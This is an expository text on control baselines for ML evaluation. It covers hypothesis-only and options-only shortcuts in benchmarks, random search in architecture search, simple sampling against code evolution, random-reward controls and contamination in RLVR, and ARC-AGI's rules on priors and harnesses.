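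Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% of the labels right, while always giving the most common label gets 34%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts that left traces in their wording. False hypotheses often contained "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping. True ones used general words, such as "animal" instead of "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Hypotheses that might be true tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose.

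Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into pairs that this classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three published systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded from this large drop that such systems rely heavily on the clues. But 72.7% is still far above chance on pairs where the clues don't help, so the system must have learned something about how the sentences relate.

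Deleting the easy pairs does not reliably fix a dataset, because it can create new clues. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that the answer is *not* a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels instead, as I-RAVEN later did with attributes.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same control on ten datasets. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69%. On one dataset it reached 86.6%, higher than the best published result with the premises, 80.6%. They add that some of this success could be legitimate. For example, a reader who knows about dogs can doubt the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" without seeing a premise. But a model that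 uses the word "nobody" to identify false sentences is relying on how crowd workers wrote the dataset rather than on knowledge of the world.

Using language models in place of the crowd workers doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such clues in machine-written hypotheses too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different models may leave similar clues.

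### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

These datasets are now mostly of historical interest, but newer tests have the same flaw. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

| Benchmark | Score from the options alone | Chance |
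|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | 51% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It raises the number of options from four to ten by adding wrong answers written by a language model. The control did slightly better with ten options than it had with four, although the change should have made guessing much harder. As in RAVEN, the method of creating wrong answers probably helped to reveal the right one.

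GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, shows how a weak control can mislead. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on it than on HellaSwag, but a model trained to look for clues does better. Training made a similar difference on MMLU-Pro, where the same small model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training.

A high score from the options alone doesn't always mean a question is bad. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it could notice that the others are hard to recycle, guess that the question is about recycling, and answer that. *BenchMarker* therefore also asks models to guess the hidden question, and reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong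 question.

A model that correctly guesses a hidden question may also be remembering it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of four medical benchmarks, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the options. The models that reconstructed more questions also tended to score higher on the ordinary test. They could have memorised more of the test, or they could have been better at working out what someone would ask. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that when models saw only the options, much longer reasoning didn't significantly improve their scores, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to be how they find the clues.

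The simplest fix is to remove the answer options. Chandak and colleagues have the model write its own answer and use a second model to compare it with the correct one. The second model agreed with human graders about as well as they agreed with each other. In the medical audit, models that had scored at or above expert level did much worse without the options. The gap between large models and their smaller versions also grew from 10.1 to 13.4 percentage points, so multiple choice had understated it.

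### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and put the questions to four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%.

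The 70–80% includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing leaves 41.5 and 23.8 points, and the share it kept falls to 57%, which is still far too high for a test of vision.

The wording of the control also affects the score. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss many that a model can answer without the image.

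Asadi and colleagues repair a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. The method would therefore delete about half of a benchmark even if its questions could be answered without the image only by chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is worse than random guessing, but only because the procedure had removed every question it had guessed correctly. The researchers advise using these scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

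In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions whose designers tried to make the image essential. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. To measure how much of this was luck, the researchers shuffled the image-free results among the questions, so that any match was a coincidence. The share was still 17.0%, only 3.2 points lower. On 164 of the 303 questions, every model was wrong both with and without the image, which suggests that these questions are hard or faulty rather than answerable without the image.

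A model that does well without images may be using general knowledge rather than a flaw in the test. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate the two by testing a text-only model before and after training it on part of the benchmark. The first score reflects what the model already knew, and the improvement reflects patterns in the benchmark. They divide the questions into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested every part.

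On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Many of its answers are predictable. For example, the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, training made almost no difference, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images, mostly from what it already knew. Removing questions with predictable answers would improve VSI-Bench, but MMMU needs questions that can't be answered from knowledge alone.

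To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of its questions with the most predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they instead removed the same number of questions at random, as a control, the advantage stayed at 12.4 points.

Some recent tests pass the control. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 visual tasks without the images and 9 with them, while people solved about 82. Comparing the two GPT-5.5 scores isn't quite fair, because the control ran without extended reasoning and the full test used the maximum. With the images but without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 did no better than the control. Still, the control's score of 2 out of 85 suggests that the text contains few clues to the answers.

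### Random search for neural networks

For a search system, the tester can remove the search strategy. *Neural architecture search* uses a program to design neural networks. People first define a *search space*, which is the hypothesis space for this task. It specifies the building blocks, how they may connect and usually a fixed overall layout. The program then tries networks from this space and uses the results to choose what to try next.

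*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two controls. *Random sampling* picks one network at random, so its average score measures the quality of the search space. *Random search* tests many random networks and keeps the best, so its score measures what a program can gain from testing networks without a strategy.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested a version of random search that stops training unpromising networks early and uses the saved time on others. The network it found misclassified 2.85% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. Another method, DARTS, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

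In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) used an even weaker baseline, random sampling. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each with the average random network from the same search space, trained in the same way. The search did worse than the average random network in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the largest gain was under 3%.

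The search space explains why. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.2% and 97.6% on CIFAR-10. Replacing the building blocks with less efficient ones lowered the scores by only 0.18 points, while changing the training procedure changed them by more than 3 points. Human designers had chosen the overall layout and the training tricks before the search began, and those choices accounted for most of the accuracy.

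This finding doesn't hold for every search space. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tried random search on NASBench-101, a collection of networks with known scores. After 2,000 networks it averaged 93.66%, while the best network in the collection scores 94.18%. A survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), also cites studies in which random search did badly in large search spaces. Testing a search method requires a space with both good and bad networks.

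### Sampling programs instead of evolving them

The same question has come up for *code evolution*, in which a language model writes a program, a computer scores it, and the model tries to improve on the better programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical bounds. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system of the same type.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two controls. Plain sampling gives the language model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, the prompt also includes three programs from the previous round and their scores. These three are chosen at random from the programs that ran without errors, so better programs are no more likely to be chosen, although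 the language model can use the scores to tell which did well.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert knowledge. The second column gives the best result from before AlphaEvolve, and the arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | Earlier best | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
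|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.14465 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points ↓ | 12.890 | 12.889 | 12.889 | 12.889 |
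| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. This is a very good result for such simple methods, but some of the wins are weak evidence. On the kissing number, for instance, both controls reached 438 against ShinkaEvolve's 402, but mathematicians already had 592. ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each improved on the earlier best result for four problems, and plain sampling did so for two. By that count, showing the model some earlier attempts helps, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate method adds nothing more.

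Expert advice in the prompt may matter more. In the circle-packing problem, the program has to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt includes the best known result, advice on where to put large and small circles, and a recommended optimisation routine. ShinkaEvolve reached its published bound in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt had no effect and four of the six runs happened to succeed, all three runs with the expert prompt would be among those four one time in five.

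Results on the uncertainty inequality are stronger evidence that people's choices matter. The problem is to find how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, can both stop being negative. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with candidate functions built from a few standard polynomials, which left three numbers to choose. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both controls searched the same family of functions and all got 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

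The original family was a hard constraint that excluded the better functions. The search was still useful for finding good values in the larger family, but the choice of search method made no difference in either version of the problem.

The controls did less well in some other areas. Plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, in only two of ten machine-learning competitions, though sequential sampling did so in six. Gideoni and colleagues also had to let both controls debug their programs, because hardly any ran at the first attempt. But on ten difficult optimisation problems, both controls beat ShinkaEvolve eight times.

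The main weakness of the study is that ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. A second run could change several rows of the table. AlphaEvolve is not public, so the researchers could only quote its published results, which probably took a much larger budget. They tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour and had help from one of its developers, so they are unlikely to have run it badly.

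The plain sampling baseline also contains prior knowledge, because Gemini 2.5 learned a great deal of mathematics and programming in pretraining. When plain sampling does well, the results owe more to the model and the people who set up the problem than to the evolutionary search.

### When a strong prompt is the better choice

Expert prompts are still reasonable when the result matters more than the method. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, make this case for programs that write optimisation algorithms. They found that example code influenced the language model's output more than any other part of the prompt, so they supplied known algorithms as examples. Their simple search generated one new algorithm at a time and kept it if it was better than the current one. Compared with six other methods, some with much more sophisticated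 searches, it had the best average rank in five of six combinations of benchmark and language model.

A strong prompt becomes a problem when a paper credits its benefits to the search method. Giving every method the same expert prompt doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt to their two controls, both did worse than with the minimal prompt, scoring 2.626 and 2.621. They suspect ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tended to make. In an earlier version of the study, plain sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve after being given a function that calculates the best radii for given circle centres. Gideoni and colleagues therefore ask researchers who announce a discovery to publish with it the prompt, the starting program and the formulation of the problem.

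## Testing whether training taught a pretrained model anything

A good prompt can bring out abilities that a language model acquired in pretraining, which researchers call *elicitation*. Further training can do the same, so a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned anything new. This is a particular problem for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. It works like this:

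1. The model writes several answers, say 16, to the same problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm works out how each answer did relative to the others. The widely used GRPO algorithm calculates an *advantage*, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
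4. The algorithm makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and the words in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns only from problems it can already solve some of the time. If its score rises from 40% to 70%, it may have learned some mathematics, or it may just be applying what it already knew more consistently.

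### Rewards from a coin toss

A simple control is to replace the checking program with a coin toss. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rewarding correct answers raised the model's accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. An early version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.6 points from rewarding incorrect answers.

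A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, yet the model still got nearly three-quarters of the improvement. But random rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, adds that some of those models got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

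### Why random rewards could raise a score

Shao and colleagues' explanation relies on *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a word's probability, typically to 20% either way. Once a word has become 20% more probable, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. Once it has become 20% less probable, the reverse applies. Random rewards push equally often in both directions, so clipping normally pulls words back towards where they started. But a word that starts at 85% can't become 20% more probable, because that would be 102%, so clipping can only pull it upwards, which happens when it falls below 68%. Over many updates, this strengthens habits that were already strong.

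Qwen often wrote computer code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers that included such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with random rewards, and for this model, writing code was correlated with better results.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words in Qwen's training. They calculated that the ordinary random pushes were at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. That ratio isn't conclusive, because random pushes tend to cancel out while a small bias adds up. But accuracy often rose even with clipping switched off, so clipping can't explain those gains.

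Another explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could complete each problem word for word from its beginning. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. The table shows how many problems each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60%.

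| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two benchmarks are newer than the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is very strong evidence of contamination. The completion test works best when the model sees only a short beginning of each problem, because some endings are easy to guess. When shown 80% of each problem, all three models completed 4–5% of LiveMathBench. A score of zero doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, since a model may have seen the same problem in different words.

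Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, while training with random rewards produced no reliable gain. That fits the contamination explanation, but the problems were also long calculations with decimal answers, so they differed from MATH-500 in more than being new.

The format of the prompt also affects the untrained model's score. The same researchers found that Qwen did much worse when they put each question in the official chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score Qwen had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such training and found that most had underreported the untrained model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained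 model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

Chen and colleagues instead point to the model's general strength. A strong model gives few wrong answers, so a random reward rarely goes to one. They found that random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. In one run without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before the training broke down. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have seen the test, didn't improve in the same way, so contamination alone isn't enough to produce a gain. It may still have contributed to Llama's gain, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge contamination in the models that version came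 from.

Their mathematics also doesn't explain why a strong model gains from random rewards. If n of 16 answers are right, their formula for the training signal that random rewards destroy, on average, is n(16 − n)/16. This is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model has less to lose. But correct rewards would have supplied exactly the same amount of signal, so random rewards destroy all of it on average.

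*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that contamination isn't necessary. The researchers tested two models on familiar benchmarks and on Operation, a set of reasoning problems that neither model could complete from partial prompts.

| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
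| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH reasoning tasks | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation. Rewarding only the format raised the score to 37.2%, so learning the format explains at most part of that gain. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. The rule is approximate, since Qwen also improved on SynLogic, which they classed as unfamiliar.

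Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, for example, suggest that clipping strengthened Qwen's tendency to reproduce memorised answers. Even Qwen doesn't always benefit from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, but failed to learn when 50% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so its peculiarities are a problem for the whole field.

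### Finding the memorised answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the model got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at both. This suggests that Qwen was developing a shortcut from the question to a stored answer instead of reasoning better.

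A further test used MATH-500 problems that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards. Restoring parts of layers 18–20 to their state before the training lowered accuracy on these problems from 98% to 86%. The same change had no effect on LiveMathBench. A separate audit checks layer 19 for signs of memorisation and, when it detects them, weakens 50 of that layer's neurons. This removed 19 of 128 correct answers on MATH-500. The audit never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

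The experiment shows that memorised answers contributed to Qwen's gain, but 109 of the 128 successes passed the audit. The researchers chose the problems in the layer experiment because the untrained model had got them wrong, yet it later scored 78% on them. A single failed attempt therefore seems to be weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

### Giving two learners the same random rewards

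*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two published checkpoints of OLMo-2, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. One came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on selected, task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to computer-generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on both sets of answers, with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

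| Training answers came from | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. It can't have gained more by producing better answers, because both checkpoints trained on the same answers, with the same wrong ones rewarded. Memorised test problems are also unlikely to explain the difference, because a program generated the problems. The later checkpoint must have had more ability that training could bring out.

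Results varied widely between runs. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. The average is the fairer result because picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens (words and pieces of words) and kept the random rewards. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the random tokens, training raised another OLMo-2 checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never scored above 23%. Random tokens and random rewards can't teach arithmetic, so this is a very clear case of elicitation.

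Random rewards were less useful at other stages. Early in pretraining, neither kind of reward helped much. At the end of general pretraining, the average gain was 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. Across twelve later checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

### How to test a claim that training worked

These experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to know what a round of training did:

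1. Test the untrained model properly, with several prompts, the recommended settings and enough room to finish its answers.
2. Train copies of the model with random rewards, and others with rewards for format only, on the same problems and for the same number of steps. Do this several times and report the average as well as the best run.
3. Repeat the experiment with models from several families.
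4. Check for contamination by asking each model to complete partial problems. Then test the models on problems that people wrote, or a program generated, after the developers had collected the training data.
5. Give the untrained model many attempts at each problem and see whether it ever finds the answers that the trained model gives.

Gupta and Joshi recommend similar checks, and the summary published with *Spurious Rewards* also advises using random rewards as a control. With that control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 are evidence that the correct answers mattered.

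However, a large gap between correct and random rewards doesn't prove that the model learned a new ability. OLMo-2 needed correct rewards for its 79.5-point gain, but training on them may mainly have reinforced some of the methods it already had. Only the many-attempts comparison tests that possibility.

### What would count as a new ability

A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so even before training it could produce any correct answer given enough attempts. In practice, what matters is how many it would need. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time before training, it has an 8% chance of solving it in eight attempts and a 92% chance in 256, so eight failures are only weak evidence that it can't solve the problem. More attempts also allow more lucky guesses. On a test where the answer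 is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing would succeed at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, so someone should also read the reasoning.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the original models did better when each had hundreds. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with their original versions, which could already write long chains of reasoning. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. On problems where training had helped under the tightest limit, the original models scored 44% and the trained ones 68%, but the original models reached 80% when the limit was 16 times as long. When the original models already had enough space to finish, training mostly made them more reliable. Problems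 that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 points. Yang checked 144 apparent examples of such problems in physics, and only 3.5% were confirmed.

Training may change surprisingly few of a model's word choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen3 model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's word wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%. Just making the untrained model start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The untrained model already had most of what it needed, but a few words can determine the whole approach to a problem, so that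 4% could include the hardest decisions.

Other researchers do report new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training stalls on the hardest problems because the model never earns a reward on them, and reports that a suitable sequence of problems can take the model beyond what it could solve in many attempts before this training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that after training with correct rewards, Qwen scored higher on their new arithmetic problems than its best of 16 attempts before training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in training but were by the end. This is weaker evidence, because a new internal feature may not let the model solve anything new. *Linear Dynamics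 in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, interprets the internal changes during training as mostly strengthening patterns that were dominant from the start.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can build new abilities by getting better at the separate steps of a task. Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on each step from 60% to 95%:

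| Length of problem | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, 256 attempts | Trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.6% | 79% | 60% |
| 20 steps | 0.004% | 0.9% | 36% |

Under the many-attempts test, the improvement on the ten-step problem would count as elicitation, because the untrained model could usually find the answer eventually, but the same improvement on the twenty-step problem would count as a new ability. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

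Researchers could settle more of this by controlling what the model sees in pretraining, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) does with an artificial task. They also need to test larger models. Gupta and Joshi found that studies in this area rarely train models with more than 32 billion parameters, so the small gains in reach that Yang measured may not hold for the biggest training runs.

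## Deciding what help to allow when learning is being tested

Nobody can remove what a large model learned in pretraining, so testing whether it can learn something new requires tasks on which that knowledge is of little use. Testers also have to decide what other help to allow. The designers of the ARC-AGI benchmarks published rules on both points and changed one of the rules after a public argument with OpenAI.

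François Chollet released the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019, alongside the essay that defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept this format but used more complicated rules, so a puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. In ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), the solver plays small turn-based games.

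### The knowledge that ARC-AGI permits

A test that requires no priors is impossible, so the designers chose priors that they expect everyone to have. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, limits the games to *Core Knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have from early infancy. The permitted priors are:

- objects, which persist, move, collide and can hide one another
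- basic geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation, holes, and the difference between inside and outside
- basic physics, such as gravity, momentum and bouncing
- agents, meaning that some objects act with intent and pursue goals

The games contain no numbers, letters or recognisable pictures such as keys and flowers, and they avoid conventions like green meaning "go". The designers also keep the games' informal names secret, because a name could hint at the goal.

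This list describes the knowledge the games require, but players may know more. A language model may have read thousands of video-game guides. The rules are meant to make those guides useless, but can't guarantee it. Very few solvers come with a readable list of their own priors. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that does, AlexNot, which Case and Danger built without any neural network. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle, guided by pattern-matchers for core knowledge. It scored only 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles.

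### How the early puzzles became familiar

The designers kept the test puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and 2 private so that no model could memorise them, but the private puzzles were much like the public ones. A developer could therefore ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the correct solutions. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles would hardly be new to the model, even though nobody had leaked them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to both benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it.

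Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of whole numbers, and the prompt contained neither the name ARC-AGI nor the colours that the numbers stand for. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training and recognised the format. This is weaker evidence that it was trained on millions of imitation tasks, since the colour code had been public for years and a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages. We also can't tell from this how many points the familiarity added to its score.

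### The safeguards in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Models are told in the prompt only that they are playing a game, that they should try to win, and how to reply. Even this supplies a little prior knowledge, because a player who knows it is a game will look for a way to win.

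Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help much less than practice did with the earlier puzzles.

A player could also win by luck. The designers map the states a level can reach, estimate how often random moves would win, and set a limit of one win in 10,000. They don't seem to apply this limit to opening levels, which serve as tutorials. In their example, the first level of a game called ls20, random play wins one time in 355. A lucky win there adds little to the score, because the first level of a five-level game counts for only a fifteenth of the total.

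The scoring also penalises trial and error. For each completed level, it divides a typical human player's number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

Finally, each game has to be new. The designers tested whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test only catches near-duplicates. Suppose the shortest solution to each game takes 100 lines. The pair fails only if a joint program takes 100 lines or fewer, but solving the first game alone takes 100. The pair therefore passes even if the second game needs only ten extra lines. If the shortest solutions take 150 and 50 lines, the pair always passes, even if the longer program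 already solves both games, because a joint program needs at least 150 lines and the limit is still 100.

### The argument over harnesses

A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory and tools during a test. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from a team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search the record of its moves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of the game tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

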